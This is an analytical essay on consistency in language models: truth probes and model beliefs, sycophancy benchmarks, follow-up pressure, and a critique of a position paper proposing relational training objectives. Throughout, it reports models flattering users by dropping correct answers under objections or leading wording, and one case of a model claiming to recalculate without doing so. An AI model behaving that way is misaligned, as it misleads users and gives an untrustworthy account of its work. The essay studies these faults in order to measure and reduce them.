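2. Coherence. It should not mark both a claim and its negation as true, and rephrasing should make no difference. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same result. It should also extend to combinations of claims.
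3. Uniformity. The same method of reading it should work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
4. Use. The model should rely on it to produce answers. Suppose researchers alter the representation so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, that is evidence of use.

No single condition, such as accuracy or coherence, is enough to show that a probe detects truth. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a probe that other researchers had selected for accuracy, and which was right more than 80% of the time on simple statements. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had apparently learned to detect something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because a probe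 that detected whether most Westerners believe a statement could also produce a fairly coherent pattern.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could have beliefs, against critics who say it cannot because it only predicts the next piece of text. They reason that the purpose a system was trained for doesn't determine how it achieves that purpose. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them reproduce. A model could likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. This argument shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that current models may have no representation that meets their conditions for belief.

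Marks and Tegmark also found some evidence against uniformity in 2023, when a model represented truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this evidence weak and argue that better methods may find a more general pattern. That is reasonable, but a more complicated method for reading a representation is more likely to find a pattern the model doesn't use, so it becomes more important to test whether the model uses the pattern.

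Later studies of models' behaviour give mixed evidence on whether models hold beliefs. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), models had to keep to an unstated choice, such as a number, during a guessing game. All of them drifted from it, at rates from about 17% to 100%. But failing to keep to an arbitrary choice doesn't show that a model lacks beliefs about the world. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers and tested whether it helped to predict the model's answers to new prompts. They conclude that describing highly capable models as holding beliefs is useful, and that the predictions generally work better for more capable models.

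A model may also have beliefs about some questions and not others. It might believe that Paris is the capital of France but have no belief about when a little-known bridge opened, and give a different date each time it is asked. None of those dates would be a lie under Ren and colleagues' definition. But the model would not meet the definition of honesty in *Truthful AI*, which requires a system to believe whatever it states.

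## Consistency when a user asks again, leads or objects

Tests with paraphrases usually put each wording in a new conversation, so the model has no access to its other answers. In a follow-up, it has both its earlier answer and the user's reaction. If the next answer is different, the model may have corrected a mistake, used new information from the user, or dropped its earlier answer without good reason.

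A model is more likely to give an answer if it has already given it in the same conversation, even if the user hasn't objected. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested this with short first-person stories in which the narrator does something that the model must judge wrong or acceptable. For stories on which a model's verdict varied between fresh conversations, they inserted its less common verdict as its earlier answer and asked again. The nine models tested returned to their more common verdict about half as often as they would have if the earlier answer had no influence, and about 40% as often when the earlier answer also gave reasons. Agreement within one conversation is therefore weaker evidence of a settled answer than agreement between separate conversations.

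### Which follow-ups should change an answer

Suppose a user asks a model when the town library closes on Fridays and gets the answer "six o'clock". The user might then reply in any of these ways.

| Follow-up | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare repetition | "When does the library close on Fridays?" | Give the same answer |
| Leading question | "It's open until eight, isn't it?" | Keep the answer and correct the user |
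| Request to check | "Are you sure?" | Check, and change only if the check finds a mistake |
| Disagreement without reasons | "No, that's wrong." | Become less confident, but usually keep the answer |
| Bad argument | "The supermarket closes at eight, so the library must too." | Keep the answer and explain why the argument fails |
| New evidence | "This week's notice on the door says eight." | Change the answer to eight |

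A model can be justified in changing its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", even though the question adds no facts, because the model may find an error when it repeats a calculation. How much weight it should give a leading question or a plain disagreement depends on what the user is likely to know. Most people know more about their town's library than about the melting point of tungsten, so their doubts about the library deserve more weight.

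*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 500 conversation scenarios, makes a similar distinction. Under its rules, a model should not abandon a supported position because of insistence, distress or status alone, but should revise it when new facts or reasoning warrant it. In its example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model has reason to agree if it sees a verified message in which the colleague admits this, but not if the team lead only says, "I need you to take my side." The model can acknowledge the team lead's frustration in both cases.

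Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that whether a change is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be right. A model that changes its answer to match a misprinted notice on a library door has reasoned well, even though its new answer is wrong. If it drops a wrong answer because the user sounds annoyed, it is right only by luck. An experiment that only compares the final answer with an answer key can't detect this difference.

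### How much an objection should count

An objection without reasons is still evidence if users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, and users object to 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 such answers, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Users object to 180 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones, so 180 of the 240 objections are to right answers. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence after an objection should be

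P(right | objection) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.75

The model should therefore keep its answer but soften it. It could reply, "I still think the library closes at six, but you could check its website to be sure." This reply makes the same main claim as the first answer, so the two are consistent by that standard, although a judge that requires each to entail the other would count them as inconsistent.

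In this example, an objection is three times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one, so it reduces the odds that the answer is right from 9:1 to 3:1. If a second user objects independently, the odds fall to 1:1. But if the first user objects again, the odds should barely change, because someone who disagreed once will probably disagree again whether or not the answer is right. A model that changes its answer only after the fifth identical objection therefore has almost no more evidence against that answer than it had after the first.

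A model that was 60% sure should drop to 33% after one objection. If the question has just two possible answers, the model should switch to the other answer. But if the question asks for a date and the remaining 67% is spread evenly over ten alternatives, the original date is still the best guess.

The rates of 20% and 60% are invented, and the real ones will vary with the topic and the users. In many experiments the researchers object whether or not the answer is right, so the objection is not evidence that the answer is wrong. This information isn't available to the model, so some loss of confidence is reasonable in these experiments too. But a single objection without a reason is rarely enough to justify abandoning an answer in which the model's confidence was 90%.

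### Leading questions

A user can also reveal the answer they hope for in the first question, and the model may shift its answer towards it, as in the MSG example of Pres and colleagues. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, tested this with yes/no questions reworded in four ways. For "Is this plant edible?", the rewordings might look like this:

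- Synonym: "Is this plant safe to eat?"
- Antonym: "Is this plant inedible?"
- Agreement-seeking phrase: "This plant is edible, right?"
- Stronger agreement-seeking phrase: "This plant is edible. You agree, don't you?"

A consistent model switches between yes and no when an antonym reverses the question, and keeps its answer in every other case. Takayama and colleagues tested several open and commercial models. Many became more likely to answer "yes" when the question was worded to seek agreement, and antonyms were especially likely to make their answers inconsistent.

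A model can say "yes" too often without deferring to anyone. To measure this tendency, Huang and Zhang ask about the same action in two opposite ways and calculate

bias = P(yes to "wrong?") + P(yes to "acceptable?") − 1

The bias is zero for a consistent model, because it says yes to exactly one of the two questions. A model that says yes to the first 70% of the time and to the second 50% of the time has a bias of 20 percentage points towards "yes". On the moral stories, the bias was at most 6.6 points in either direction before the user applied any pressure. Under pressure, it moved towards "no" more often than towards "yes", by up to 26 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a test included only the question of whether the action was wrong, part of this bias towards "no" would look like a change of judgment.

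Agreement-seeking phrases and later pressure can therefore push answers in opposite directions, at least in these two studies. The studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Researchers often attribute sycophancy to training on human ratings, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Takayama and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because some of the tendencies they found were already present before that training, and later training did not fully remove them.

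### What happens when users object

Later tests build on two studies from 2023. Sharma and colleagues replied to a model's correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", a test that *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) still uses. The FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues tested whether a model abandons its first answer after a single challenge, and found that accuracy fell after the challenge. Later studies used longer conversations. *SPINE* (2026) runs conversations of up to 25 turns and bases each challenge on the model's latest reply.

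*Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions and challenged only the answers that were right at first, over eight rounds. The eight challenges included "Are you sure?", a wrong suggestion, an insult, a claim to be an expert and a claim that most people disagree. None offered evidence about the question itself. One experiment repeated the same challenge in each round, and another used all eight in random order.

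Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest initial accuracy, at 85% compared with 78% for GPT-4o, but it was less consistent than GPT-4o under follow-up. Over the follow-up rounds, GPT-4o averaged 71% accuracy and Claude 63%. Claude also first switched between right and wrong answers sooner, after 4.4 rounds on average compared with 6.8 for GPT-4o. Repeating one challenge had little effect on accuracy, but varied challenges caused sharp drops for Claude and Qwen. Telling GPT-4o that the user was friendly made it less accurate (64%), which suggests that a cooperative tone can make a model easier to sway.

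Li and colleagues also propose a score in which each round counts less than half as much as the previous one. If each round counts 0.4 times as much as the one before, the weights of the second to eighth follow-up rounds add up to about 0.67 of the first round's weight. A model that is right only in the first of the eight rounds therefore scores higher than one that is wrong only in the first. That ranking suits a user who acts on the first reply, but not one who waits for the end of the conversation.

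*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. In the debate part, each model defended an assigned side while the user repeated the same disagreement without arguments. The researchers measured roughly how many turns passed before the model left its side, and how often it switched. On average, Qwen2.5 7B lasted 0.83 turns and switched 2.63 times, while the 72B version lasted 4.90 turns and switched 0.02 times.

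A model can consistently defend an assigned side without being right. In another part of the study, the user asked a question containing a false premise and defended that premise in later messages. Llama-3.3 70B held its assigned side for 4.85 turns in the debates but rejected the false premise for only 1.90 turns. A model also scores low if it never notices that the premise is false, so part of this gap may reflect missing knowledge rather than giving in to the user. The user's messages also differed between the two parts, which could contribute to the gap.

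Hong and colleagues also compared models before and after training to follow instructions. Among debates where the first reply took the assigned side, Qwen2.5 7B kept to that side in the second turn 71% of the time before this training and 15% after. But for the 72B model the figure rose from 89% to 100%, so the training doesn't always make models less consistent.

Huang and Zhang tested eleven newer models in about 760,000 conversations. Each contained a question, an answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. In a matching control, they deleted only the user's line. They subtracted the rate of change in the control from the rate under pressure to remove changes that would have happened anyway. The table shows this difference, in percentage points, for four models on the moral stories.

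| Model | User states the opposite verdict | User questions the answer without naming a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

GPT-5 mini looks much more sycophantic than Haiku 4.5 in one column and much less so in the other. Across ten models, the rankings correlated at 0.82 on average under different opposing opinions and at 0.88 under different polite challenges, but the correlation between the two kinds of pressure was −0.01. That correlation was higher when the models had to answer yes or no instead of writing a free reply, so the answer format also affects which models look alike. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a similar difference in smaller models. Challenges without content changed 38.6% of Llama-3.1 8B's answers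 but only 10.7% of Mistral 7B's, on questions that each model had shown it could answer correctly.

An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where a model's verdict already varied between fresh conversations than on stories where all 21 earlier verdicts agreed. This fits the calculation above, since an uncertain model should need less evidence to change its answer. But even on stories where it had always given the same verdict, Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often than in the control, which is hard to justify when the user has given no reasons.

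### Corrections and surrenders

The flip rate is the share of answers that change after a follow-up. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each changes 20 answers after an objection, a flip rate of 20%. The first corrects 15 wrong answers and changes five right answers to wrong ones, so it ends with 90 right. The second changes 20 right answers to wrong ones and ends with 60 right. A third model that also starts with 80 right and never changes its answers is perfectly consistent under pressure, but it ends with 10 fewer right answers than the first.

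Let A₀ be the accuracy before the follow-up, r the share of right answers that the model spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The accuracy afterwards is

A₁ = A₀(1 − r) + (1 − A₀)c

At 90% accuracy, a model gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so a follow-up raises accuracy only if c, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is more than nine times r, the share of right answers it spoils. If both shares are 20%, accuracy falls from 90% to 74%, even though the model is no more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. A fall in accuracy after a challenge therefore doesn't show that a model is more likely to change its answer when it is right.

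Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with rebuttals of four strengths on mathematical and medical questions. They classified 58.2% of the responses as sycophantic. Changes from wrong to right made up 43.5% of all responses, and changes from right to wrong made up 14.7%. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reuses the test but counts only the harmful changes, from right to wrong, because a change from wrong to right is not clearly an error.

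The 14.7% is a share of all responses, including those where the first answer was wrong, so it understates how often the models abandoned a right answer. The models corrected a wrong first answer in 43.5% of responses, so at most 56.5% started from a right one. They therefore abandoned at least 14.7 / 56.5 = 26% of their right answers.

A model is much more likely to correct a wrong answer when the user names the right one than when the user only says "that's wrong". In *Not One Belief* (2026), empty challenges made models abandon right answers, but neither these challenges nor asking again corrected wrong ones. For short factual answers, almost all of a challenge's effect came from the answer the user named. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, criticises earlier benchmarks for treating such details of the challenge as fixed. It cites work in which measured sycophancy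 changed substantially when the user's input was a question instead of an assertion.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested the two kinds of change separately. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one without support. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with relevant evidence, such as an encyclopedia passage or a worked solution. The researchers also presented the note as the user's own claim. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

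| Model | Right answers given up without evidence | Wrong answers corrected from a note | Wrong answers corrected when the user makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 was much better than the other models at distinguishing unsupported suggestions from evidence. The Llama models gave up right answers after an unsupported suggestion more often than they corrected wrong answers when given evidence. The two rates come from different questions, and the ones a model first got wrong are probably harder. All four models are small, so the percentages are weak evidence about leading systems.

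*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) tested pressure from other models instead of a user. Unanimous wrong answers from these models increased harmful changes much more than unanimous right answers increased corrections. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha measures whether a model accepts right suggestions while resisting wrong ones, and calls this correction selectivity.

Huang and Zhang found that similar-looking changes can come from very different behaviour. In their arithmetic test, a program repeatedly updates two counters, and the model must say whether one of them passes a threshold. When the user politely questioned the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones, usually by working through the problem again. It showed new calculations in 15% of replies without pressure, and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges and opposing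 opinions. Of the replies with new calculations, 85% to 94% ended with the right answer.

Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones when the user stated an opposing opinion. Of its replies that showed no calculations, 98% changed the answer. In one example, it said it was recalculating, showed no calculations, and gave a new wrong value. The researchers could see only the written replies, so they can't rule out hidden calculations, but the results show that the model wasn't reliably correcting itself.

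Some of these studies measure consistency under pressure, which is the share of answers that stay the same after the follow-up, and others measure accuracy under pressure, which is the share that are right after it. The two are equal if all the first answers were right, because any changed answer is then wrong.

| Study | First answers under pressure | Consistency under pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
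|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | right only | time until the first change | average over the follow-up rounds |
| Hong and colleagues, debates | an assigned side | time until the first switch and number of switches | not measured |
| Fanous and colleagues | right and wrong | share of changed answers | changes split by direction |
| Huang and Zhang, moral stories | either verdict | changes beyond the control | not measured |
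| Huang and Zhang, arithmetic | right and wrong | changes beyond the control | changes split by direction |
| Ma and colleagues | right, with wrong ones tested on evidence | share of right answers kept | losses and corrections measured separately |

### Defending a mistake

A model that never changes its answer would keep every right answer in Li and colleagues' test and win every debate in Hong and colleagues' test, but it would also never correct its mistakes. A test can detect this only if it includes wrong first answers and gives the model a good reason to change them.

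Shapira and colleagues tested four recent models by having a user suggest answers to multiple-choice questions. The model had answered half of the questions wrongly, and for these the suggestion was right. For the other half, the suggestion was wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestion came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert, the rates rose to 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5.

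Opus 5 looks less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it is also less likely to accept a suggestion from a good source. Neither model treats suggestions from a good source very differently from other suggestions. The averages combine good and bad suggestions, so they don't show which model was more accurate afterwards. Greater certainty in its first answers may be part of the reason Opus 5 changes them less, since a more certain model will change its answers less often whoever makes the suggestion.

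Shapira and colleagues compared each model with and without instructions not to be sycophantic. With the instructions, the models followed users less often, but they also followed reliable sources less often. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four recent models). Ma and colleagues found that training smaller models to resist pressure often has the same side effect.

Deference to users may be partly a general tendency to use whatever information the conversation contains. Shapira and colleagues tested this idea by telling models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false claim changed the answers about as much as it did without this instruction. Tailoring answers to please the reader therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the effect, although training on human approval may still have helped create the tendency.

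Models that resist pressure can also become unpleasant to talk to. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing. The models tended to give way or, when told to prioritise accuracy, to become cold and dismissive. Consistency does not require this coldness, because a model can respond to a user's distress without changing its factual claims.

A model's own written reasoning can make a mistake harder to correct. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers to arithmetic problems with derivations that contained one wrong step. When challenged, the model abandoned these answers less often than wrong answers given without a derivation. The effect of the challenge was 29 points smaller under one wording and 41 points smaller under another. Sonnet 4.6 still corrected the faulty derivations in 57% and 38% of its replies under the two wordings,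 and abandoned correct ones in only 6% and 4%. On new problems, however, they could not confirm that correct derivations protected Sonnet 4.6's answers, and for Haiku 4.5 the effect reversed when the user stated an opposing opinion.

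## The argument that consistency is a neglected goal

Researchers usually treat sensitivity to wording, sycophancy and contradictions between related facts as separate faults with separate remedies. Pres and colleagues argue that these faults have a common cause and that developers should train against it directly. Their case appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a type of paper that defends a view. It proposes a framework and reports no experiment. The argument rests on four premises:

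1. Standard training and evaluation score each answer alone.
2. Some failures show only when someone compares the answers to related questions.
3. Better single answers haven't removed these failures, and more data may not remove them either.
4. It is easier to specify how two answers should relate than what each answer should be.

Pres and colleagues conclude that developers should optimise for consistency itself. They want training to reduce particular kinds of inconsistency, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, but they don't ask for perfectly consistent models.

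### Pointwise and relational objectives

A training objective is a formula that scores a model, and training adjusts the model to raise the score. In supervised training, developers supply questions x with the answers y that they want, and the objective is to

maximise Σ log p(y | x), summed over all examples

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y when it receives question x. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer ŷ, and a program or another model rates it. The objective is then to

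maximise Σ E[reward(x, ŷ)], summed over all questions

where E is the average over the answers the model might write. Both objectives are pointwise, which means that each term of the sum contains one question and one answer. No term depends on whether two answers agree.

A relational objective scores the answers to two related questions together:

maximise E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

Here φ is the consistency score from the beginning of the discussion, 0 if the two answers keep the rule and −1 if they break it. The same formula works for larger groups of questions. A model could maximise it by giving one useless answer to everything, so Pres and colleagues combine it with a pointwise objective L:

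maximise L + λE[φ]

The number λ sets how much consistency counts. In the MSG example, suppose a reward model has learned that users like agreement, so it gives 0.9 to a reply that agrees with the user and 0.7 to one that corrects them. The table shows the sum of the rewards for both users, with λ set to 0.5.

| Reply to the user who thinks MSG is safe | Reply to the user who thinks it is harmful | Sum of rewards | φ | Total |
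|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | harmful | 1.8 | −1 | 1.3 |
| safe | safe | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| harmful | harmful | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

On rewards alone, the best policy is to tell each user what they want to hear. With the consistency term, this policy scores lower than either consistent pair, as it would for any λ above 0.2. But the two consistent pairs tie, so the pointwise part of the objective has to make the true answer score higher than the false one.

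Pres and colleagues describe two other ways to combine the objectives. One makes consistency a hard constraint by allowing only models that never break the rule (E[φ] = 0). A model that samples its answers gives every token some probability, so it can't meet this condition exactly. In practice, a program has to discard inconsistent answers as the model produces them.

The other method finds the consistent pattern of answers that is closest to the model's present behaviour and pulls the model towards it:

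maximise L − min KL(q ‖ p), over all consistent q

Here p is the model's probability distribution over answers, q is a distribution that satisfies the rule, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. (The plus sign in the published formula is presumably a misprint, because it would push the model away from q, contradicting the description.) Developers can approximate this by sampling sets of answers and training the model on the sets whose answers agree.

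The framework covers much more than paraphrases, because one question can also be about the model's behaviour on another. For example, a model that correctly predicts the positions of planets should be able to state a rule that gives the same positions. The framework also includes training a model on its own grades of its summaries, since this brings what the model writes into line with what it rates highly. This breadth helps researchers share tools, but it weakens inferences from one case to another. Evidence that a model improves its summaries by grading them is no evidence that training on paraphrases would improve its factual answers.

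### What a comparison adds

An evaluator with a complete answer key could catch a contradiction by grading each answer separately, because at least one of two contradictory answers is false. In the MSG example, a grader who knew the research could give the reply "harmful" a reward of 0.2 instead of 0.9. Telling each user what they want to hear would then earn 1.1 in total, and telling both that MSG is safe would earn 1.6, even without a consistency term. The example therefore illustrates a badly chosen reward at least as well as it illustrates the limits of scoring answers one at a time.

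Other faults can be found only by comparing answers. Suppose a man and a woman with the same qualifications ask a model what salary to request for the same job, and it suggests £42,000 to him and £39,000 to her. Both figures may be reasonable, and no answer key would mark either as wrong, but the difference between them is a fault. Pres and colleagues treat this kind of bias as a failure of consistency and hold that answers should not differ predictably with the user's background. Testing for this requires more than one pair of answers, because sampling noise alone might produce a gap of £3,000. Comparison is also the only check available for questions that have no answer key.

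The claim that standard training scores each answer alone is true of both pointwise formulas, but it can mislead because one network produces all the answers. Training on one question therefore also changes the answers to others. If the training data contain two wordings of a question with the same answer, pointwise training pushes the model towards that answer for both wordings, which makes it more consistent without a relational term.

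Some existing methods compare several answers. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, for instance, trains a model to prefer the answer it gives most often across several attempts at the same problem. But every attempt uses the same prompt, so the method does not directly address differences in wording.

### Better models and more data

Pres and colleagues point out that sycophancy, sensitivity to wording and factual contradictions persist even though developers have trained more than thirty models at the scale of GPT-4. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it was too sycophantic. But these failures can persist while becoming rarer, and stronger models tend to be more consistent.

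Faghih and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models of different sizes. The table uses their results on the GSM8K math problems. "Grade changed" again means that the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings. The chance rate is how often this would happen if the two grades were unrelated. If a is the accuracy on the original wording and m is the accuracy based on the most common grade, the chance rate is a(1 − m) + m(1 − a).

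| Parameters | Accuracy on original wording | Grade changed | Chance rate | Changed ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7% | 17.7% | 47.4% | 0.37 |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1% | 11.4% | 29.2% | 0.39 |
| 4 billion | 90.8% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 0.34 |
| 8 billion | 93.2% | 4.8% | 14.1% | 0.34 |
| 14 billion | 94.6% | 3.3% | 11.6% | 0.28 |
| 32 billion | 94.2% | 4.1% | 12.5% | 0.33 |

The share of changed grades falls by about three-quarters from the smallest model to the largest. Most of this fall comes from higher accuracy, which leaves fewer grades to change. Relative to chance, the figure falls only from 0.37 to 0.33. Users still benefit from fewer changes, but scale seems to help mainly by increasing the number of correct answers, and much of the sensitivity to wording remains on the other questions. The Qwen3 models date from 2025 and are small by current standards, so the pattern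 may not hold for the largest systems.

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) changed the context of a question by putting an irrelevant sentence before it, while leaving its wording alone. For example, they put a remark about tourists at a castle before a calculation about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They compared 30 answers with such sentences to 30 without. Among 26 models, newer ones were generally more stable, though even the strongest were not perfectly stable. This trend comes from a single multiple-choice test of school statistics.

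*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) finds that phrasing also affects models with 72 and 120 billion parameters. Scoring each multiple-choice option using several paraphrases instead of a single wording narrowed the gap between English and Spanish accuracy from 4.4 to 1.9 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and from 4.0 to 2.7 points for Nemotron 3 120B. The scores came from the probabilities of the options, which is the kind of grading that Hua and colleagues criticise, so the effect on free-text answers could be smaller.

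The case against relying on more data is weaker. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency can emerge from pointwise training if the data are regular enough and cover enough cases, and the model is flexible enough. They doubt that coverage will improve much, because developers have nearly used up the text that is easy to collect. But covering more paraphrases doesn't require new facts about the world. Language models can easily reword existing questions, and if the developer knows the answer to a question, pointwise training on eight rewordings will push the model's answers to all eight towards it. Pres and colleagues list the ease of generating such data as an advantage of their framework. A relational objective adds the most when nobody has supplied an answer, or when the problem is that two acceptable answers differ.

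### Whether relations are easier to specify

The best argument for specifying relations between answers, rather than the answers themselves, is that one relation can cover any number of questions. An answer key needs an entry for every question, but the rule that paraphrases should get the same answer applies even to questions that nobody can yet answer.

Pres and colleagues anticipate the objection that their framework only moves the difficulty, since someone still has to choose the relations and collect the related questions. They reply that checking whether two answers agree, or proposing a related question, is much easier than writing a consistent answer from scratch. Language models can do the checking on a large scale, and training only has to select among behaviours the model can already produce.

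That reply compares checking with writing, but a developer choosing between the two objectives has to compare checking a pair of answers with checking a single one. The single answer is easier to check with an answer key, but the pair is often easier without one, because anyone can see that 1932 and 1937 are different years without knowing when the bridge opened. Some relations do require expert knowledge. Only someone who knows that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug can tell that "Is paracetamol safe in pregnancy?" and "Is acetaminophen safe in pregnancy?" are the same question.

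The position paper's own rules show how easy it is to specify a relation badly. Its rule for contradictory statements penalises a model that correctly calls both of them false. Another rule applies when two users belong to groups whose principles prescribe different behaviour. It requires each reply to satisfy the principles of the user's own group and not to satisfy those of the other.

Suppose a vegetarian and someone who avoids pork for religious reasons each ask for a dinner recipe. Their principles differ, but a lentil curry suits both. If a developer labels this as a case of differing principles, the rule counts recommending the curry to both as a failure. Pres and colleagues avoid this by reserving the label for cases where no single reply would be acceptable to both users. The developer then has to work out in advance whether any reply could suit both, which may take as much thought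 as answering the question. Pres and colleagues believe current language models could make this judgment, but they don't test it.

### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if all four premises are true, training for consistency may not be the best remedy. Developers could also correct the rewards for single answers, or have a system compare several candidate answers before it replies. Pres and colleagues mention the second option and changes to the model's architecture as other ways to enforce consistency. To choose between these remedies, developers would need experiments that compare the resources they require and their effects on accuracy.

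The claim of a common cause also needs testing. Pres and colleagues, in their summary for general readers, attribute sycophancy, sensitivity to wording and confident falsehoods to training models to get each response right without any mechanism to keep responses consistent. But each fault has other possible causes. Rewards for agreement can produce sycophancy, as the MSG table shows, and missing knowledge can produce confident falsehoods.

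Pres and colleagues suggest that training on some kinds of consistency may carry over to other kinds, just as training on some instructions gave models a general ability to follow others. An experimenter could test this by training a model only on neutral paraphrases and measuring whether it becomes less sycophantic. If it becomes steadier under paraphrase but no less sycophantic, the two faults probably need separate remedies. *Self-CTRL*, a later experiment by some of the same researchers, trains a model's explanations and behaviour to match, which is a different kind of consistency.

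Another reason for caution is that researchers have often built structure into models by hand, only for larger and more general models to overtake them. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that they would impose structure on a model's behaviour and leave its architecture free. That avoids one drawback of the older methods, which made the model's design less flexible. But someone still has to choose the relations by hand, and a larger model might learn them without help.

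### How far researchers have neglected consistency

Pres and colleagues call consistency constraints "under-studied", but this is hard to maintain for the measurement of sensitivity to wording. Novikova and colleagues cite dozens of studies in their review of consistency research from 2019 to 2025, and many more have followed. Researchers have also done much work on consistency across the turns of a conversation, although they usually call the problem sycophancy.

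Free-text answers have received less attention than multiple-choice ones. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing a multiple-choice benchmark question led models to select at least two different answers in 15% to 30% of cases. Some free-text tests are very small. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but lists only two pairs of paraphrased prompts. A judge model scored each pair 0 for a contradiction, 1 for minor differences and 2 for agreement, so each model's total could take only five values.

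*AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of open-ended answers, includes a larger check in an appendix. It reworded the prompt in five ways and collected ten answers per wording from each model. One model's average score was 5.16 under the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 under the others. Under criteria set in advance, two wordings counted as stable if the models' rankings correlated at 0.9 or more and their scores differed by no more than one point on average. Few pairs met the ranking condition, although sampling noise may be partly responsible because each model gave only ten answers per wording.

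In their survey, Novikova and colleagues found "surprisingly few approaches" that increase consistency, and sorted them into two groups. Some train a model to answer similar inputs alike, and others try to make its reasoning agree with its final answer. They think these methods mostly reduce inconsistency without addressing its causes, and call for research on how a model's internal representations and early training produce it.

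Consistency training is less neglected in late 2026 than it was in early 2025. Besides Choi's work on paraphrased questions, *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains models, without labelled answers, to withstand changes in the prompt. In the March 2026 preprint of their position paper, Pres and colleagues wrote that earlier work had mainly evaluated sycophancy. In the accepted version, they cite three studies from 2025 and 2026 that train models to resist biasing cues.

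Novikova and colleagues identify other gaps. The vast majority of studies use English, and most rely on automatic scores without human judgment. Very few examine whether an attacker could make a model inconsistent by subtly changing a prompt.

Neither the survey nor the position paper counts how often AI companies report consistency when they release a model, so neither shows that companies neglect it. Reporting it could be simple. Faghih and colleagues suggest publishing strict accuracy, average accuracy over wordings and best-case accuracy. A developer could add the share of answer pairs that agree, which would also show whether wrong answers change with the wording.

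### Possible reasons for neglect

The table separates evidence that each obstacle exists from evidence that it has affected research, because an obstacle can exist without being the reason researchers avoid a subject.

| Proposed reason | Is the obstacle real? | Has it affected research? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks count single answers | Yes, most use one wording per question | Probably, since benchmarks shape what researchers report |
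| Averages hide changed answers | Yes, as Faghih and colleagues found | Plausible, but no direct evidence |
| Researchers don't agree on terms | Yes, according to Novikova and colleagues | They think it hinders progress, but don't measure the effect |
| k wordings cost k times as much | Yes, by simple arithmetic | Yes, in at least one study |
| Equivalence is hard to certify | Yes, paraphrases can drift | Yes, it has influenced the design of studies |
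| Researchers expect scale to fix the problem | Scale helps, but researchers' expectations are unmeasured | No direct evidence |

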